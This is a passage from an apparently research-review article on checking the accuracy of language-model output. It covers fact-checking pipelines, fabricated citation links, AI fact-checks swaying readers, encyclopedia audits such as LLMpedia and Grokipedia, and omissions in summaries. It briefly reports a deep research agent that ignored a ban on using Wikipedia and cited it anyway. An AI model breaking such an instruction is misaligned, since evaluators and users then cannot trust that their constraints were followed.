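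Supported text isn't always more accurate, so Gao and colleagues also had PaLM extract a short answer from each passage and compared those answers with the answer key. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5% on the factual questions and lowered it slightly on the yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) reran RARR with models including GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and RARR again raised the scores for support only a little.

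In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions about the facts in it, answer those questions and revise the draft. This method, called Chain-of-Verification, uses no outside source. In the paper's illustration, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

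Checking can work because models often answer a short question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a long answer. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. It did best when it answered these questions without seeing its draft, since a model that can see its mistakes tends to repeat them. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions.

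| Task | Correct items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.79 |
| Harder lists, from Wikipedia categories | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| Biographies | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

The biography figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the average FActScore, which rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. A Llama-based judge with access to retrieved passages scored the biographies, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. The list results don't have this problem because their answer keys came from existing databases. On the easier lists, Llama dropped almost three quarters of the wrong names but also more than a third of the right ones.

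RARR and Chain-of-Verification used different models, texts and measures, so comparing their gains doesn't show how much a reference source adds. A better comparison comes from the biographies, where Chain-of-Verification scored 71.4% overall and Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot, scored 61.6%. Perplexity did better on very rare facts, though. Self-questioning seems to recover facts that the model learned but failed to use in a long answer, but a checker needs a source for facts the model never learned.

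### Medical answers checked against guidelines

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested adding a fact-checker to retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o answered each question using seven passages from medical guidelines. It then split the answer into facts, typically seven, and checked each one against seven newly retrieved passages. It rewrote the false facts, checked them again up to three times, and worked the corrections into the answer.

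People with medical training compared the answers before and after checking:

| Questions | Number | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
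| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Altogether, checking improved about 41 of the 215 answers and made about nine worse. Nearly half of the improved answers concerned cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide on cancer treatment. These cases were more complex than the other questions, and the guidelines did not answer them directly. This set showed the largest gain but was rated less rigorously than the second set in the table. One medically trained scientist, supervised by a co-author, rated it, whereas four physicians independently rated the second set without knowing one another's scores or other identifying details.

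The paper's abstract reports up to 50% of answers improved and 80% of hallucinations detected, but these figures come from different models and questions. The 50% comes from GPT-4o on the tumour board cases, where it detected only 25% of the hallucinations. The 80% comes from MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. Both detection rates are rough because only 1% to 3% of the facts were hallucinations, or about five in total on the tumour board cases.

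Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. Both methods started from answers that already drew on the guidelines, so the comparison shows what looking up each fact again adds. GPT-4o scored the answers against lists of points that a good answer should contain:

| Model that wrote and revised the answers | Initial score | After fact-checking | After self-refine |
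|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Small models gained the most from fact-checking, which makes sense if they make more mistakes that a guideline can correct. But these scores are a poor measure of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Llama 3.2 3B, a far less capable model. Vladika and colleagues suggest this may be because they wrote the prompts with GPT models in mind. The scoring also rewards answers for covering more points, which self-refine can do but a checker that only corrects existing claims mostly cannot. In the first row, where self-refine had its biggest gain, GPT-4o was judging its own revisions. When GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4o's answers to the tuning questions for correctness, the average score was 66% both before and after fact-checking.

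Masimov and colleagues' test of a cardiology pipeline gives more detail about the errors, because human reviewers audited the checker's verdicts. The first check found 284 real errors, and 49 flagged errors remained in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues call this a reduction of "roughly an order of magnitude", but they compare the 284 wrong claims with 32 answers that contained errors. Counted in claims, the reduction is about sixfold.

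Even that leaves out the roughly 450 errors that the checker is estimated to have accepted. If they all stayed in the answers, the total number of errors fell from about 736 to 501, or by roughly a third. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors is 95 to 963, which would put the reduction between 19% and 62%.

With any one search method, a single run of the pipeline flagged 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that reviewers eventually confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so the extra runs may have flagged errors that weren't in the first answer as well as errors that the first run overlooked.

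### Dead and invented links

Checking whether a cited web page exists is much simpler than checking a medical claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that answer questions with web sources. They counted a link as dead if it failed to connect or returned an error, except for errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors. They classed a dead link as fabricated if the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy of the page.

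| System | Dead links | Fabricated links |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Across all ten systems, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were fabricated. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, fabricated 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search chatbots. Nearly all of that difference comes from Gemini's agent, which gave 113 links per report. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share of its links than most of the search chatbots did. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as fabricated probably led to real pages.

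Later tests on experts' questions used newer models, which have also since been superseded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dead links in 4.0% of its mathematics citations and 17.4% of those on healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether a link works and looks for an archived copy. The models could call it while answering 435 of the questions and replace any bad links:

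| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The same tool helped repair the links and scored them. This matters less than it would for factual claims, since whether a page loads doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but the scores miss dead links among those the tool could not classify. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser and found 11% dead. At that rate, the links in the last column would add about two percentage points of dead links for GPT-5.1 and Claude and one for Gemini. The figures without the tool presumably miss dead links to a similar extent. Rao and colleagues also report a breakdown in which 2.4% of the links GPT-5.1 proposed with the tool are classed as dead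 or probably fabricated, so "below 1%" may be too favourable for that model.

The models may also have produced fewer bad links because they gave fewer links overall. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question on the full set of questions without the tool, but 11 on the smaller set with it. The tool also didn't help when a model ignored its results. GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept proposing links that urlhealth had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still didn't work.

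A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A model could replace every dead link with an irrelevant live one and get a perfect score from urlhealth. Rao and colleagues point to a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

### Harm from revision

Attaching sources after the text is written can also mislead readers, who may assume that the sources listed below a passage, up to five of them, cover all of it. After RARR's edits, 57% of the sentences in PaLM's factual answers still lacked full support from the evidence, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend marking the sentences that remain unsupported.

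Revision can also make a correct statement false. A passage about the television series *In the Heat of the Night* correctly stated that it had aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network from NBC to MeTV. In another case, RARR made a passage inconsistent by correctly changing the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but keeping the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

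The cardiology audit shows how often such harm follows from a wrong verdict. Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags of the same claim and followed each claim to the final answer:

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims that the checker refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the verdict | 1 | 12 |
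| Still refuted after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system fixed 64% of the real errors, but of the correct claims it wrongly refuted, it made 20% false and weakened another 23%. A weakened claim may be safe but less useful to a doctor who needs the exact threshold for a treatment. The same happened to 11 of 18 claims that the guidelines didn't cover but other medical sources supported.

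The harm from checking depends heavily on the model. In Vladika and colleagues' tests on the tuning questions, GPT-4o never turned a correct fact into a false one after mistakenly flagging it. MedGemma did so in 44% of such cases and Llama 3 70B in 50%, although mistaken flags were rare. MedGemma still improved 30% of answers and worsened 6%. OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama, worsened more answers (10%) than it improved (4%). *MedSNIP* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even models with stronger reasoning abilities can wrongly mark correct medical text as false, a pattern called over-criticism.

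One remedy is to require a second model to agree with a refutation before the system changes anything. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 606 of the first checker's refutations, using the same passages. It agreed with 234 of the 284 refutations that had caught real errors and with 113 of the 235 that were plain mistakes by the checker. If the system had rewritten only claims that both models refuted, 61% of its corrections would have addressed real errors, up from 47%, but it would have left 50 more real errors uncorrected. Requiring GPT-5.4's agreement would also have prevented nearly half of the 44 recorded harmful corrections.

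Disagreement can also indicate which claims a person should review. The physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims found errors in three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 had disputed, compared with two of the other 89.

### Effects on readers

If a system shows its verdicts instead of changing the text, the benefit depends on what readers do with them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with a button that revealed those fact-checks, or with fact-checks written by people. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it.

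The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though this drop could be due to chance, and made almost no difference when people could choose whether to see them.

ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It labelled three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. The experiment therefore compares a good fact-checker with a poor one, and it doesn't show that people respond worse to a machine's verdict than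 to an equally accurate human one.

Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its verdict was uncertain. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. The second effect complicates the design of fact-checking agents, because an "insufficient evidence" verdict apparently made some readers more inclined to believe a false claim, but it rests on only two headlines. People who chose to view the fact-checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people who chose to view them may already have differed from those who didn't.

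ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, and it had no web search to help with recent news. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) obtained more favourable results with a live chatbot that participants could question as much as they liked. It suggests that the results differed because the earlier model lacked web search and wasn't set up for fact-checking, the earlier headlines varied widely in age, and participants in the earlier study saw only screenshots. Wrong verdicts still swayed people's beliefs in the newer experiment. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received tailored replies moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 in the control group.

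Explanations can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared model explanations with search engines in experiments with 80 crowdworkers, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. The explanations helped people verify claims more efficiently, except when they were convincingly wrong.

Doctors can also rely too much on a language model's wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found both effects. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse, although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The suggestions were diagnostic advice rather than fact-checks, but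 a doctor who relies on a fact-checker's wrong verdict faces a similar risk.

In a randomised trial, *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians trusted cancer treatment recommendations substantially more when these were presented as separate claims linked to guidelines than when they came with conventional explanations. Higher trust helps patients only if it increases more for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. At the detection rates Vladika and colleagues measured on their tumour board cases, the check would have missed about half of the false facts.

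*Beyond AI advice* supports a different arrangement, in which the person and the model judge a claim independently and a rule combines their answers, so the person can't simply defer to the model. This may also help people keep their skills. Conner-Simons, in *MIT study finds reliance on AI for news verification weakens users' own*, reports that people who had relied on AI to verify news became worse at spotting misinformation once they no longer had it.

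## Claim-by-claim audits of encyclopedia articles written by models

Encyclopedia articles are a convenient test of a model's accuracy because nearly every sentence states a fact about one named subject. In an audit, researchers have a model write many articles under known conditions, such as with or without a search engine. They then split a sample of the articles into claims and check each claim against evidence the model did not choose, since a model can pick pages that support its claims. A fact-checking agent follows the same steps, but an audit only grades the articles and does not correct them.

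### LLMpedia: articles written from memory

For *LLMpedia*, the largest such audit, Saeed and Razniewski had three models write roughly 1.3 million articles without searching, between January and March 2026. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. A DeepSeek model and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each, and the rest came from smaller runs on set topics. Each of the three main runs began with an article on Vannevar Bush, in which the model marked people, places and organisations as links. A filter removed generic terms such as "engineer" and merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". The model then wrote articles on the remaining subjects, marked links in those, and so on. Because the researchers chose only the first subject in these runs, the articles could cover subjects they would not have thought to include in an exam.

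GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. It also checked them separately against up to three web pages, excluding Wikipedia and its copies. Saeed and Razniewski had scored 133 sites for quality, from 100 for Britannica down to 72 for WebMD, and accepted any page with a score of at least 60. Other sites with addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org automatically received 70, so they also met the threshold.

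The main results for GPT-5-mini come from 1,000 articles drawn at random:

| Evidence | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Selected web pages | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 97.7% |
| Selected web pages, only subjects without a Wikipedia article | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |

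Precision is so much higher than the supported share because it leaves out the unverifiable claims. In the first row, Wikipedia supported 68.4 of every 69.6 claims it could settle, or about 98%. (The published 97.1% is an average over articles.)

The precision means that when Wikipedia covers a claim in one of these articles, it almost always supports the claim. The supported share means that a reader who looks up a random claim will find it confirmed about two times in three. If the verdicts are right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68%, if every unverifiable claim is false, to 99%, if every one is true.

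Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with the scores above 90% that leading models get on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and conclude that such exams make models look too reliable. The comparison is loose because every exam question has a known answer, while some claims in the articles could not be verified. GPT-5-mini scored above 90% on the claims that Wikipedia could settle. The audit does show that a large part of what a model writes is outside what exams test.

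The last row of the table also leaves out 122 subjects for which the search found no usable page. If all the claims in those articles count as unconfirmed, the share of supported claims for subjects outside Wikipedia drops from 57.6% to about 41%. Across the whole random sample, Wikipedia, or the web for subjects without a Wikipedia article, confirmed about 57% of the claims.

### How far to trust the checker

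One human annotator reviewed 99 of the checker's verdicts based on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "refuted" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the checker's errors largely cancel out, since the annotator judged 37 claims to be supported and the checker 33.

That argument works only for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the audit, "supported" verdicts are more than twice as common as "insufficient" ones, and "refuted" verdicts are rare, so the other two groups contain too few mistakes to offset the wrong "supported" verdicts. If the annotator rejected 12% of all "supported" verdicts, the supported share would fall from 68% to between 60% and 62%. The rejected claims, about eight of every 100 audited, would be unverifiable or false. Even if only a quarter of them were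 false, the refuted share would more than double.

This correction is rough because it rests on four rejected verdicts out of 33. The published counts also conflict, since the annotator agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts but the paper lists only 24 claims that the annotator judged refuted. A second review, of verdicts on web evidence, covered only 30 claims.

### Why a small test scored about 90%

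Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tried eight settings with GPT-5-mini, generating 5,000 articles with each and checking 500. With the settings they later used for the million articles, Wikipedia supported 89.5% of the claims and left only 6.0% unverifiable. The main run scored 21 points lower, mostly because it went much further from its starting point:

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
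|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Subjects close to Bush, such as the Second World War and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tend to be famous. The first 5,000 articles of the main run were all within three links of him, but 96% of the run's subjects were at least four links away. A test on the first few thousand articles is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

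Distance doesn't explain the whole difference between the two runs. Subjects two or three links away scored 80% to 85% in the main run, below the small test's 89.5%. The small test also had a higher share of refuted claims, 4.5%, than the main run had at any distance.

### Obscure knowledge or plausible invention

As the table shows, the refuted share hardly changes with distance, while the unverifiable share grows tenfold. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover what the model knows. Their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA*, in one place more cautiously describes the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination" and says the evidence is not enough to determine which.

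Some of these claims are certainly knowledge. In the companion paper's example, an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and left six undecided. Web pages then supported five of those six.

Other results suggest that models invent some of their unverifiable claims. On 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims but 79.1% of Llama's. Refuted claims account for only about three points of that gap, so the rest must come from unverifiable claims. Llama is the weaker model and is unlikely to know more obscure facts, so it probably made up a fair number of its extra unverifiable claims.

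One setting in the small test supports the same reading. When GPT-5-mini wrote a fact sheet about the subject before the article, the unverifiable share fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. Wikipedia's gaps were the same in both cases, so part of the unverifiable share depends on how the model writes. The fact sheets raised the cost by about a third, and the main run did not use them. Letting the model reason for longer raised the unverifiable share to 7.3% and the refuted share from 4.5% to 8.2%.

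The most direct way to find out whether the unverifiable claims are true would be to give a random sample of them to specialists with access to archives and printed books. A cheaper way is to add sources gradually and record what share of the newly settled claims are refuted. If that share stays near 1% or 2%, most of the claims still unverified are probably true, but if it climbs, the model is inventing claims.

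Researchers could also have the model write the same article several times with some randomness. Facts it has learned should tend to recur more than inventions, although a firmly learned mistake would recur too. LLMpedia has only one version of each article. The companion paper acknowledges that LLMpedia's method can also produce articles on subjects that don't exist, and every claim about an invented person would be unverifiable. Checking that the subject exists is therefore a sensible first step for any fact-checking agent.

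### The comparison with Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has not disclosed how it produces the articles. Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the most edited Wikipedia topics that Grokipedia also covers, had GPT-5-mini write about each from memory, and checked both sets of articles in the same way:

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
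| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable in Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Supported by selected web pages | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by selected web pages | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording (0 to 1) | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

The similarity score measures shared vocabulary and gives more weight to rare words. Grokipedia's articles were about twice as close to Wikipedia's wording, yet Wikipedia supported fewer of their claims. Saeed and Razniewski call this the retrieval trap. A system that rewrites retrieved pages can match Wikipedia's wording and still get facts wrong, for instance by mixing up people who share a name. They found one Grokipedia article that combined a politician with a basketball player and another that combined three men called Martin Schmidt.

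The comparison is good evidence that resemblance to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee accuracy. It is weaker evidence that writing from memory is more accurate than writing from sources, because different models wrote the two encyclopedias using different procedures. Article length may also matter. The checker took at most ten claims from each article, and a 7,000-word article probably contains more minor details that Wikipedia lacks. Those details could explain much of the gap in unverifiable claims, but they explain the doubled share of refuted claims less well. The 2.9-point gap in support from web pages is close to what chance could produce.

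### Articles written from sources

A model that writes from retrieved pages makes different mistakes. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an early system of this kind from Stanford University. STORM reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics to find several angles on the subject. For each angle, one model plays a writer who asks questions, and another plays an expert who answers from web searches. STORM then outlines the article and writes it section by section, with citations. In the tests, GPT-4 wrote the final text.

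A small Mistral model classified about 85% of the sentences as supported by the cited pages. Shao and colleagues examined the unsupported sentences in ten articles and found that the writing model had most often joined information that its sources didn't connect, rather than inventing it outright. One article stated that religion had always been the most important aspect of life in the Hawaiian town of Lahaina, citing a page about religion in Hawaii that doesn't mention Lahaina. Another gave June 2020 as the completion date of the Crimean Bridge, although the source reports only that the bridge opened to freight trains that month and that passenger trains had been crossing since December 2019.

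Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 of STORM's articles with those of a simpler retrieval system. They preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 comparisons, mainly for organisation and breadth, but rated the two almost the same for verifiability (3.80 out of 7 for STORM and 3.85 for the simpler system). Seven of the ten complained of an emotional or biased tone, which came from the articles' web sources.

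Checking claims one at a time does little to catch bias. In one part of LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a left-leaning, conservative or neutral viewpoint. Left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 times more per 1,000 words than conservative ones. Yet for any one model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points across the three viewpoints.

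**WikiCrow.** The best-known claim that a model can beat Wikipedia comes from Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. Their system, WikiCrow, searches scientific papers and writes articles about human genes. An article took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50. They generated articles on 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub, drew statements from both versions, and gave all citations the same format to hide their origin. Four expert researchers then graded the statements without knowing which encyclopedia they came from:

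| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that counted | 171 | 169 |
| Cited, and the source supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source doesn't support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The paper calls WikiCrow's summaries "significantly more accurate" than Wikipedia's, but graders were told to mark a statement correct if its cited source supported it, and to ignore whether it was true in general. A true statement with no citation therefore counted against Wikipedia, as did one that linked to a database where the reader had to work out the answer. Skarlinski and colleagues reviewed the unsupported statements and judged that 16 of Wikipedia's 42 and 10 of WikiCrow's 23 had a citation problem, meaning that another source in the article probably supported the statement. WikiCrow also had fewer of the remaining errors, 12 to Wikipedia's 26, which were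 mostly statements that contradicted or went beyond the sources.

The result is impressive for 2024, but it covers one narrow subject, and human genes are not one of Wikipedia's strongest areas. Of the 19,255 genes that Skarlinski and colleagues listed, only 3,639 had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. The grading was also difficult, and experts agreed on 31 of the 40 statements that two or more of them graded.

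**Newer agents.** More recent agents have faced a harder comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, used 100 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had created between March and December 2025 and that had passed the review for "Good Article" status. In December 2025, they asked deep research agents to write about the same subjects without using Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked how many of the facts in the Wikipedia article also appeared in the agent's version, and whether each of the agent's statements agreed with its citation. The table shows six of the eleven systems:

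| Agent | Wikipedia's facts covered | Statements supported by their citation | Statements that conflict with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.8% | 41.7% | 7.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.2% | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.8% | 67.0% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.1% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| LangChain's open agent with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 67.6% | 10.5% |
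| LangChain's open agent with GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 24.7% |

Every agent covered less than a third of the facts. In the article on parasitic ants, every agent gave the general definitions but missed exact figures such as gene counts. The coverage score is somewhat unfair because an agent gets no credit for true and relevant facts that the volunteers didn't select. The citation scores are also lower than they should be, since some cited pages were behind paywalls and Perplexity's agent cited only some of the pages it used.

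Between 3% and 7% of the agents' statements conflicted with their own citations, and conflicts with Wikipedia were more common. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of conflict with its citations (2.9%) but by far the highest with Wikipedia. A checker that only compared GPT-4.1's statements with the pages it cited would have missed most of its conflicts with Wikipedia. Some agents also ignored the ban on using Wikipedia. A third of the Perplexity agent's statements cited the Wikipedia article it was supposed to match. Wang and colleagues removed such statements before measuring coverage.

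### Summaries of a given source

Summarising should be easier than writing an article, because the model has the source in front of it and doesn't need to search or remember. The main difficulty for a checker is omission because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect. Suppose a study finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50 over six weeks, and a summary says only that the study found the drug lowered blood pressure. A checker will find a sentence in the study that supports this claim, yet a reader may conclude that the drug works for everyone.

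This kind of error is common. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on summaries of financial analysis, cites a 2025 finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that model-written summaries of scientific studies often left out details that limited the findings and stated the conclusions too broadly. It also cites evidence that summaries of opinions can strengthen the majority view and weaken the minority one.

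In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), models either summarised reports of real events or retold them as stories. Both kinds of text often dropped content, added material that wasn't in the source, and blurred who had made a claim. Dropped content and blurred attribution were more common in the summaries. Stories had additional errors about who was responsible for what, including reversed roles, which never occurred in summaries. For 661 articles, only one of the two versions was distorted, and in 587 of these it was the story.

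Blurred attribution is hard for a checker to catch. Suppose a report says that a company's lawyer called an accusation baseless, and the summary calls the accusation baseless without mentioning the lawyer. The summary's key words all appear in the source, so the checker has to treat "the lawyer said" as part of the claim to catch the error.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists associated human-written summaries with poor grammar, choppy sentences and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" without the word "oxygen". They listed a lack of errors and omissions among the signs that a model had written a summary, though they did notice some mistakes by the models, such as calling a summary a systematic review when it was not one. They also valued qualities that would not count in a summary's favor when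 it is checked against its source, including warnings that it was too early for firm conclusions and the removal of errors in the source.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. Karkehabadi and colleagues do this without word matching by changing one fact in the source, for example "six weeks" to "six months", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. If the probability barely drops, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. The size of the drop also varies with the summary's wording, so it is only a rough sign of whether the summary includes the fact.

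The method also needs someone to choose which facts to test, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source. Leaving that choice to a model is risky. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites a 2025 study by Trienes and colleagues that found only weak agreement between models and people about what matters in a text.

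## What has been observed in Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In the audits above, researchers had a model write the articles and knew how it wrote them. They don't have that control with public encyclopedias, but they can see what happens in ordinary use, when a company publishes millions of machine-written articles or a student pastes a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia, and the errors reach real readers.

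More evidence of this kind wouldn't fill its main gaps. xAI keeps its procedure for Grokipedia secret, so outsiders can see an error by its chatbot, Grok, but not the step that caused it. They also have no unchecked versions of the articles to compare with the published ones. Many reviewers chose articles about themselves or articles they already had reason to doubt, so their findings are better evidence of which errors occur than of how often they occur.

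### Grokipedia's origin and sources

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, and "add, modify and delete". By that description, Grokipedia began as a huge fact-checking job, with Wikipedia as the text under review and the open web as the reference source. Many articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". According to EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move*, from a European network that studies disinformation, the label also shows how many weeks ago the check took place. The site had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026.

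Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's original entries within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did this study independently.) Of these entries, 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. Passages in the entries with the notice had an average similarity score of 0.90 with the matching Wikipedia article, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.77 for passages in the other entries. Some entries without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's typo, "Commissioned on 1996".

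Grok's rewriting was concentrated in articles on disputed subjects and in those that Wikipedia's editors had rated highest, which were among the articles volunteers had already checked most carefully. Of 2,056 entries on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the licence notice.

To judge the sources, Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia's editors have often debated. They also used quality scores that other researchers had compiled from several sets of ratings of news sites:

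| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sites they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites they have blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only for entries without the licence notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites with an outside quality score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

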